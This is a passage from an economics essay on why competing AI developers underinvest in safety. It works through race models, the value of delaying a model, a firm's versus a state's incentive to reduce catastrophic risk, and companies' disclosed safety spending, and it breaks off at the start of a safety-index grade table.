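Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer 5 in postponed revenue and save it 8 in expected losses from accidents. A developer without competitors would do the testing, even if it cared nothing about outsiders. Now suppose a rival would use the month to win customers worth 6. Waiting would then cost 11, so the developer releases the model without the extra testing. If both companies waited, neither would lose customers, and each would be better off by 3 than if both skipped the testing.

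The 6 is business stealing, since the rival gains only what the developer loses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, points out that companies competing this way end up in similar relative positions, all having invested less in safety than they would have preferred.

A government that pays for asteroid defence doesn't lose market share to a neighbouring country that doesn't pay for it. AI is a partial exception, because governments may also fear being overtaken. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this fear leads the competitors in a race between the United States and China to minimise the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes. Its main evidence is that major AI companies closed safety teams, but they could also have done so to save money or because they thought the risk was low.

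Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements are weak evidence that competition is the cause, since a company that wants to move fast anyway could also use competition as an excuse.

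*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some independent support. Participants raced against an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. A simplified game can't measure how strongly competition affects a company, but the results suggest that people take risks to catch up that they would otherwise avoid.

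### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this motive. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

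A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
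- The probability of disaster rises by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

The gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60 per cent.

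If e is zero, teams take every precaution, no matter how many teams there are. In this model, the only drawback of safety is a lower chance of winning, and a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for the others. Competition is therefore enough to create the danger, even though neglecting safety saves no money.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team takes risks to compensate if it knows it is weak, as does a strong team if it knows that a rival is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh found that transparency helps, but the firms in their model can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas the teams in this one choose only once.

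### Racing for something with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

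They also found that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and "hope to be the one that wins".

To put invented numbers on this reasoning, suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100. Otherwise, it earns the winner 100 and the loser nothing. The winner expects to lose 20 on average and the loser expects to lose 60. If two evenly matched firms race, each expects to lose 40:

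| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −40 | −20 |
| Firm stays out | −60 | 0 |

A firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, although both would prefer that neither did. A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn about AGI while spending billions of dollars to build it. For the same reason, a firm may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common constraints reduce the pressure on firms to sacrifice safety.

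### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from the harm that developers do to one another. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for capability research. Each uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

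A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each ends the period with a valuable business, and one also wins the prize of commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it.

Slower capability research leaves more time for safety research but also means more months of living with dangerous models. Gan weighs these effects by adding up the risk in each month to get a cumulative hazard. For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.

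A developer accepts another month of delay only if

V > Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, k measures how much an early arrival helps to win the prize, and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The formula follows from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting:

1. The shared hazard falls by only V/N, because the other developers are going as fast as before.
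2. The developer receives its profits a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value.
3. Its chance of winning the prize falls, which costs it a further k(N − 1)p/N.

Waiting is worthwhile if the first amount exceeds the other two together. Multiplying everything by N gives the formula.

Gan's baseline sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, k at 0.075 and p at one half. With this k, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A month's delay lowers a developer's expected value by 0.25 per cent through discounting and by 2.5 per cent through the lower chance of winning. The developer gets only a third of V in return, so delay is worthwhile for it only if V is more than three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

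A common rule is a limit on pace that binds every developer at once. If all three wait a month, the shared hazard falls by the whole of V and nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is the delay in receiving profits, so another month is worthwhile if V exceeds r, or 0.25 per cent. A competing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
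|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |
| Total for a competing developer | Nr + k(N − 1)p | 8.25 |

The hazard externality is the part of the shared risk that a developer adds by moving faster but ignores because others bear it. The contest part is business stealing. Arriving a month earlier raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points and lowers each of its two rivals' chances by about 0.8 points.

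In the baseline, V falls as developers slow down, so a lower hurdle leads to a slower pace. Competing developers use half their computing power for capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they would use 0.06 per cent and take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

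Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the 69 months, a share of 0.06 per cent is larger than all the computing power the developer had at the start. Such a share is therefore not a complete halt. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

### How much of the extra risk competition explains

In the baseline, competition between developers raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 6 per cent under the common rule to 75 per cent. If the winner of the prize were chosen by lottery, developers would gain nothing by arriving first, and the chance would fall to 12 per cent. By this measure, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91 per cent.

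We could instead first make each developer count all of the hazard its own research adds, which would lower the chance from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the contest afterwards would lower it to 6 per cent, so the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the total fall.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard needs V to be three times as large as the private cost of waiting, and that cost includes the lower chance of winning the prize. The contest therefore adds 7.5 points to the hurdle when developers ignore two thirds of the hazard, but only 2.5 when they count all of it. Neither order is more correct than the other, so Gan also reports the average. He repeats the calculation for a full-speed risk of 25 per cent:

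| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Value of V that a competing developer demands | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

On average, competition between developers explains more of the extra risk than the hazard externality does in the dangerous scenario, but less in the milder one.

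### More developers

Adding a developer raises the hurdle for everyone, because each then bears a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from:

| Developers | Value of V each demands | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% a month | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% a month | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% a month | 95%, the maximum | 81% |

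These figures assume that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, the pressure to race peaks at three developers, and with more than three, each may slow down. Total risk still rises with each added developer up to five, the largest number Gan tests.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they assume that more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

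### When one developer slows down

Suppose one of Gan's three developers adopts the common rule's pace and the other two do whatever suits them best. They cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

The rivals slow down a little because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. But they still have to beat each other. By Gan's formulas, the value of V they demand falls only from 8.3 to about 7.5 per cent a month.

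Whether rivals slow down when one developer slows slightly depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the rest of a developer's business, they speed up. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It says competitors should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, and everyone can end up better off.

Gan concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but 27 per cent of the common rule's reduction is a reasonable result for one company out of three. The figure looks small partly because it measures the probability of catastrophe, which the other two developers are dangerous enough to keep high. Measured by cumulative hazard, the cautious developer's share is about 41 per cent.

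Developers could all promise to keep the slower pace, but each would gain by breaking the promise, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gan's model, developers choose one pace for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish cheating, so they can sometimes slow down together.

### When every discovery is shared

The contest would disappear if every developer published its capability findings immediately. All three would then advance together, and nobody could get ahead by doing more research.

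The hazard externality would disappear too. If results are shared, research that would have brought one developer's own arrival forward by a month brings everyone's forward by a third of a month. The developer gains a third of r from earlier profits, and the shared hazard rises by a third of V, so it does the research only if r is greater than V, the same test as under a common rule. Developers slow to the equivalent of 0.06 per cent of computing power, compared with 0.33 per cent if only the contest is removed.

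Publication discourages safety research when a company can't charge others for using the results. Here, the same lack of reward makes everyone safer by discouraging capability research. Gan leaves out the cost of the research. Including it would give developers another reason to leave the work to their rivals.

The result depends on complete and immediate publication. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps its lead in the meantime, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to get ahead. Foreign competitors and people who want to misuse the findings could also read them. Publishing a company's safety spending is a different policy, because it doesn't give rivals any of the company's discoveries.

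### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. He also assumes that competing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses k to produce that result. At this pace, V is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, so in the model the remaining 7.5 points come from the contest.

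Any other reason for haste would therefore look like competition. A developer might hurry because its managers want the prestige of being first, or because they underestimate the danger. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, V would be only 0.63 per cent at the assumed pace, which is less than 0.75, so developers would go at least this fast without competition. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates, but a developer that disagreed would probably go this fast even without a rival.

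The formula is more reliable than the percentages. Competition raises the threshold for delay as long as arriving early helps a developer win something valuable, but the size of the increase depends heavily on k. The chance of catastrophe from competition is 75 per cent, but it would be 49 per cent if k were half as large and 81 per cent if k were twice as large.

Evidence about AI markets could narrow this range. If the prize is still half of the industry's value, Gan's formula implies that k is only about 0.01 for a full-speed risk of 25 per cent. A year's lead would then improve a developer's odds against a rival by about 12 per cent, compared with 150 per cent in the dangerous scenario. The lower figure is more plausible if customers can easily switch to a better model, and the higher one if a lead speeds up a developer's own research.

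The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. Gan sets the productivity of this research so that a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the research made no progress, delay would only prolong developers' exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

Finally, the model counts only effects on the developers. It leaves out the benefit to customers of getting better models sooner and the deaths a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. The figures of 65 and 44 per cent therefore describe the difference between competing developers and an industry that acts together to maximise profit. They don't show how much of the difference between competing developers and the best outcome for society comes from competition.

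### Is competition just another externality?

Business stealing is an externality because a developer that speeds up reduces its rivals' chance of winning without compensating them. An account based on externalities can therefore include competition if it counts losses to rivals as well as harm to outsiders. The damage comes from the risks that developers take to win, since business stealing by itself only transfers gains from some companies to another.

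Making developers pay for accidents would therefore correct only part of the problem, unless they also had to compensate rivals for taking their customers. In Gan's baseline, a developer that bore all the hazard it added to the industry would still demand a V of 2.75 per cent a month, because it could still win the prize by hurrying. The chance of catastrophe would be 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule.

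A charge that also covered outsiders' losses could offset the effect of the contest. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders nine times as much as it costs the industry. A developer that expected to bear the whole loss would count ten times as much harm, so it would accept a month of delay if V exceeded about 0.28 per cent, which is close to the common rule's 0.25 per cent even though the prize is as large as before. But no developer could pay for so large a loss, so the threat of damages after a catastrophe wouldn't have this effect.

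Ending competition would not make developers count harm to outsiders. A common rule removes most of the danger in the baseline only because a catastrophe would ruin the developers too.

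## A firm's incentive and a state's incentive compared

Developers and governments both neglect losses that fall on outsiders. We can compare their incentives by calculating how much each would gain from the same measure, one that lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

### What one measure is worth

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone. A state has 340 million people, about as many as the United States, and values a statistical life at $10 million. A developer is worth $1.4 trillion and would lose all of it. Their gains from the measure are:

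State: 0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

Firm: 0.001 × $1.4 trillion = $1.4 billion

The state gains about 2,400 times as much as the developer. The 0.001 cancels out, so the ratio is the same for any reduction in risk. The ratio is large because the developer is worth about $4,100 per American, while the state counts $10 million per American.

A value of $1.4 trillion is realistic for a leading developer in late 2026. OpenAI hoped to raise money at that valuation, but investors settled on $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq the same month. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* puts its market value at roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December, which appears to exclude employees' stock options and restricted shares.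 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* includes them and gives a value of around $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83. That implies about $2.2 trillion at the December price of $122.

The ratio depends on several other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | State's gain | Firm's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion | $1.4 billion | 2,400 |
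| Firm worth $2.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $2.2 billion | 1,550 |
| Life valued at $7 million | $2.4 trillion | $1.4 billion | 1,700 |
| Life valued at $7 million, and five people in nine die | $1.3 trillion | $1.4 billion | 940 |
| State of 10 million people | $100 billion | $1.4 billion | 71 |
| One citizen in a hundred dies | $34 billion | $1.4 billion | 24 |

The firm's incentive is closer to the state's when the state or the disaster is smaller. A country of 140,000 people that put the same value on life would gain the same amount as the firm. A disaster that killed 140,000 Americans and bankrupted the firm would cost the state and the firm the same amount. The last two rows assume that the disaster ruins the firm, which for anything short of a global catastrophe depends on how courts and customers respond.

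Other ways of valuing the state's gain lower the ratio, but the gain is still hundreds of times the firm's. These alternatives matter because the original comparison arguably mixes two kinds of value. The firm's owners could sell their $1.4 billion of extra equity, but the state can't spend its $3.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley also try counting $100,000 for each year of healthy life. Discounted by 7 per cent a year for ten years, the same cut in risk is worth about $412 billion to Americans, or 580 times the firm's gain discounted in the same way. If the state ignored lives and counted only the output it would lose, $31 trillion a year with a discount rate 5 percentage points above the growth rate, it would gain $620 billion, or 440 times as much as the firm.

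More than 8.2 billion people are alive, according to the US Census Bureau figure in Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). At $10 million a life, the measure is worth $82 trillion to the world as a whole. The state captures about 4 per cent of this and the firm 0.0017 per cent. The state would therefore stop spending when its last dollar produced about $24 of benefit for people now alive, and the firm when its last dollar produced about $59,000. If lives outside the state are valued at $1 million each, these figures fall to about $3 for the state and $8,000 for the firm.

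Including future people lowers both captured shares in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the comparison between the firm and the state.

A state with a strong incentive may still fail to act on it, as the low spending on asteroid defence suggests. The firm's weaker incentive matters only for measures that cost it more than $1.4 billion. A developer controls its own models, so it may be able to cut the risk they pose much more cheaply than a government can protect its citizens from pandemics. But delay is expensive. A developer that discounts its profits by 0.25 per cent a month, as in Gan's model, would wait only about 12 days for a 0.1-point reduction in risk, even if no rival could take its customers in the meantime.

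### The lives of owners and employees

The firm's $1.4 billion leaves out the value its founders and employees place on their own lives. Anthropic has seven co-founders and, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, about 5,000 employees. If each founder values staying alive at $10 billion, like the executive in the earlier example, the measure is worth another $70 million to them. At the official $10 million a life, it is worth $50 million to the employees. Adding both amounts lowers the ratio only to about 2,240. If the employees valued their lives at $100 million each, as they may be rich enough to do, the ratio would still be about 1,700.

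Control of the company makes more difference. The founders together own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that a special class of share will let them largely run the company indefinitely. The measure would add $150 million to the value of their shares, and their own safety is worth another $70 million to them. But they bear only a tenth of what the company spends, and other shareholders bear the rest. They would therefore approve the measure at any cost up to $2.2 billion, compared with $1.5 billion if they considered only the share price.

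Suppose the founders would also give up $100 to save a stranger's life, which is one hundred-thousandth of the official value of a life. With 8.2 billion strangers, the measure is worth another $820 million to them, and they would approve spending up to $10.4 billion on it. Even slight concern for humanity can affect their decision more than concern for their own lives, provided that they can spend other people's money on the measure.

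The measure would also protect ordinary shareholders' lives. Someone with $10,000 of Anthropic shares would gain $10 as an investor and, at the official value, $10,000 from a lower risk of death. This shareholder should be willing to lose the whole investment to pay for the measure. But the share price doesn't reflect the $10,000, because a buyer of the shares would be just as safe without buying them. These shareholders also can't vote for more safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run.

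Many investors also own shares in other companies that a catastrophe would destroy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia are together worth $12.5 trillion, by Marketplace's figures. If a catastrophe destroyed these three companies and a $1.4 trillion developer, an investor who owned the same fraction of all four would lose about ten times as much as from the developer alone. A developer run for such investors would spend more on safety, though its managers would have to accept a lower share price for the sake of other companies' profits.

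### Share prices and elections

So far, the comparison has ignored when the benefits arrive. Imagine a homeowner who plans to sell this year and knows that the roof will fail in ten years. Repairing it now costs $10,000, while a later owner would pay $30,000 to deal with the failure. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that later bill is equivalent to about $18,400 today. A buyer who knows about the roof will offer that much less for the house, so the seller gains by repairing it, even though it would fail only after the sale.

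The mayor of the same town has less reason to repair the school roof before leaving office, because a mayor can't sell the office to a successor for more when the school is in good condition. Suppose a repair produces $1 of benefit every year forever. An owner who can sell the right to those benefits values them at $20 today. A politician with four years left who counts only the benefits in that time values them at about $3.55. The politician may also care about a party's reputation or the town's future, but these are less reliable motives than the prospect of a sale.

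Shares give a company's present owners the same reason to look ahead. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, yet investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, so they must expect large profits later. If OpenAI earned nothing for ten years and a constant profit from then on, and investors discounted future profits by 10 per cent a year, that profit would have to be about $324 billion a year to justify the valuation. Few politicians can expect voters to reward them today for benefits so distant.

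But investors pay only for benefits the company can sell or losses it can avoid. If the homeowner's chimney is likely to fall on the neighbour's house, the buyer deducts only what a court would make the owner pay. A prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, has the same limitation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. According to the Los Angeles Times, the filing does warn that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", but investors have no reason to pay less for the company because of harm they won't bear as owners.

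Even the part that owners do bear would be hard to see in the share price. Cutting the risk of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points should raise Anthropic's share price by about 0.1 per cent, or 12 cents on a $122 share. The shares rose by 9.3 per cent on 3 December alone, and had been as low as $73.85 eight days earlier. A lower risk of extinction would also raise other companies' share prices, so a manager whose pay depended on beating the market would get no credit for it.

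### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

If share prices made companies patient, companies would fund slow research whenever it promised enough profit. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, a 2015 study of cancer drugs, Budish, Roin and Williams tested whether companies do this.

An American drug company usually has to show that a new cancer drug extends patients' lives before selling it. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains why this requirement favours drugs for late-stage cancer. A trial can show a benefit quickly if most patients would otherwise die soon, but a trial with healthier patients may take ten years or more. The company usually patents the drug before the trial begins, so a longer trial leaves fewer years to sell it without competition.

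Companies concentrate on late-stage cancers, but this alone doesn't prove that they avoid slow research. Early cancers might be harder to treat, or patients might want drugs for deadly cancers more than drugs for early ones. Budish and colleagues therefore used leukaemias and lymphomas as a comparison. Regulators often accept blood counts as a surrogate endpoint for these cancers, an early sign that stands in for survival, so a trial needn't last longer just because patients live longer.

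If slow trials discourage research, treatment of the less deadly leukaemias and lymphomas should have improved more than treatment of other cancers with similar survival rates. Budish and colleagues found this pattern when they compared American five-year survival rates in 1973 and 2003. Survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

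The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that regulators relied on surrogate endpoints in 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 per cent for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research spending. It also reports that each year cut from the time it takes to bring a drug to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 per cent.

Williams (2019) reports in *What inventions are we missing?* that the survival gap between the two groups of cancers corresponds to 1.07 years of life per patient. Across all patients diagnosed with cancer in the United States in 2003, this comes to about 890,000 years of life lost, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The estimate assumes that other cancers would have followed the pattern of blood cancers if their trials had been as short. Blood cancers may be easier to treat for biological reasons, in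 which case the loss is smaller.

A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, disputes the idea that companies avoid cancers with long survival times. It found that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Five-year survival at stage III is about 72 per cent for breast cancer and 99 per cent for prostate cancer, compared with 20 per cent for stomach cancer at stage IIIA. But breast and prostate cancer are also very common, so they offer large markets. The study doesn't show how much companies would have invested if the trials had been shorter.

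Budish and colleagues suggest that the research is missing because managers or investors are short-sighted, or because they correctly foresee that the patent will expire too soon. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, the researchers could not determine how much each explanation contributed. Only short-sightedness contradicts the argument from share prices, since owners who care about distant benefits as long as they can charge for them would be expected to avoid research whose patent expires too soon.

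Some of the effect seems specific to private companies. Long delays go with less research in both sectors, but MDedge, a medical news service, reports that the relationship is significantly stronger for privately financed trials than for public ones. In this case, governments and other public funders coped better with a long wait than companies did, even though politicians, unlike shareholders, can't profit from a successful trial by selling shares.

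AI developers face a similar problem when safety research takes many years. By the time a method is useful, a rival may have copied it, or the model it was meant for may be obsolete. Developers also have no accepted measure of catastrophic risk comparable to a blood count in medicine, so they can't easily show investors or customers that a slow project is working.

### Evidence on corporate short-termism

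Other work suggests that some managers are short-sighted about research in general. *A double-edged sword*, a study of institutional investment in entrepreneurial firms, reviews evidence that managers cut research spending to meet short-term earnings targets. Rapid trading by large investors adds to the pressure, as do stock analysts' forecasts, especially for managers who might lose their jobs if they miss one. Safety research is easy to cut if its benefits are distant and hard to see.

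The main counterargument is that short-sighted companies miss profits that others can capture. If a company drops a profitable ten-year project to improve this quarter's earnings, an investor can buy the company cheaply, restore the project and sell at a profit later. This keeps markets from undervaluing long-term benefits that investors can recognise. OpenAI's valuation is consistent with investor patience, but it could also reflect excessive optimism.

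Anthropic's shares provide a small test of whether investors punish a firm for delaying a model for safety. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists this among the news on a day when the shares opened about 5 per cent higher. Strong revenue growth and the prospect of joining a major share index could account for the rise, so it doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently didn't punish it severely.

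Founders who can't be voted out also have more freedom to ignore the market. When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But it still needs investors and customers. The Korea Times puts its commitments to buy computing power at nearly $900 billion, almost seven times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand before the listing. A fall in the share price would make the difference more expensive to raise and reduce the pay of employees who hold shares.

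### Harm that is only years away

Short horizons matter most when the danger is distant. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss a hundred years from now counts for about 0.1 per cent of its value, while a loss in three years counts for 82 per cent. Ord's estimates of existential risk cover a century, but many people who worry about AI expect the greatest danger much sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company thinks it must do to keep up with its rivals.

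If a catastrophe could happen within three years, many of today's politicians would still be in office and today's voters would be among the victims. Elections would then explain less of the government's neglect, and shareholders would lose much of their advantage in foresight. But the gap between the firm's and the state's shares of the benefit would remain. A developer would still capture 0.0017 per cent of the world's benefit from preventing the disaster, whether it was three years away or thirty.

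Foresight can even make a developer less careful. If investors expect the leader in AI to earn enormous profits for decades, they will put a high value on winning the race, and a month's delay that lowers a company's chance of winning will cost it more in expected profits. A patient owner also has more to lose in a catastrophe, but shares that loss with others and may have to win the race to get most of the profits.

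When a danger is near, present people are more likely to protect future people by protecting themselves, even though future people still have no say.

### A few developers and nearly two hundred states

One advantage developers have over governments is that there are fewer of them. Five developers form 10 pairs, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. A small group can negotiate more quickly, and each member is more likely to notice if another breaks a promise. Each also has more influence on the result, which is why Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones.

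Suppose five developers are worth $1.4 trillion each, and a measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs $4 billion. A developer that paid for it alone would lose a net $2.6 billion, and two that split the bill would lose $0.6 billion each. Three would each come out about $70 million ahead, so a developer that wanted the measure would need only two partners. But all five would prefer to be one of the two that don't pay.

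A perfect bargain among developers would achieve less than one among states. All five developers together gain $7 billion from the measure, about 1/490 of what the United States alone gains. If every state joined an agreement, they would together capture the entire benefit to people now alive.

An agreement about AI would also be easier to reach than the number of states suggests. Nearly two hundred countries would benefit from a safer world, but only a few have frontier developers to restrain. The United States and China could accomplish much on their own, whereas an agreement about dangerous pathogens would have to include many more countries, because any country with a laboratory might create one.

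The group of developers can also change. If the existing companies agreed to slow down, a newcomer could catch up more easily. Nairametrics reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October. Two American companies can ask a court to enforce a contract between them, but an American and a Chinese company have much the same problem as their governments, which have no common authority above them.

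Only a few firms are competing, but none has been willing to slow down first. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

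## What developers have provided in practice

If developers neglect safety because other people receive most of the benefit, and because rivals would profit from any delay, their behaviour should show it:

- They should spend more on safety that customers notice than on safety that protects everyone.
- They should make expensive promises only on condition that rivals do the same.
- They should prefer a rule that binds every developer to acting alone.

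Companies' preference for common rules depends on competition. A company that ignored harm to outsiders and had no rivals would oppose any rule that cost it money.

### What companies disclose about their effort

Spending on safety would be the most direct evidence, but developers disclose very little about it. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that replied, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not give their size.

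Figures for total spending on computing power don't show the share used for safety research either. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If safety research used 5 per cent of that, as Gan assumes, it would have cost about $450 million.

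OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year of March 2026. One billion dollars is about 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue at its recent rate, but some of it will go to causes other than AI safety. The money is also a gift from a shareholder, not part of the company's budget.

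An earlier promise from OpenAI shows why pledges are poor evidence of spending. In July 2023, the company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it did not grow with the company's computing power. If that power doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 1.25 per cent of the total after four years.

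Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022. The figure is old and mostly reflects academic research. Companies leave much of their research unpublished, so article counts don't measure how they divide their effort.

Even complete accounts wouldn't show whether developers spend too little on safety, because Samuelson's rule applies to the next dollar spent, not the total. If another $100 million of safety work would prevent $50 million of expected harm, a developer should not fund it, even if its safety budget is tiny. If the same work would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, even a developer with a very large safety budget is spending too little. To judge whether a 2 per cent share is too low, we would need to know how much harm the next project would prevent.

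### Grades for different kinds of safety

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The grades run from A+ to F:

| | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
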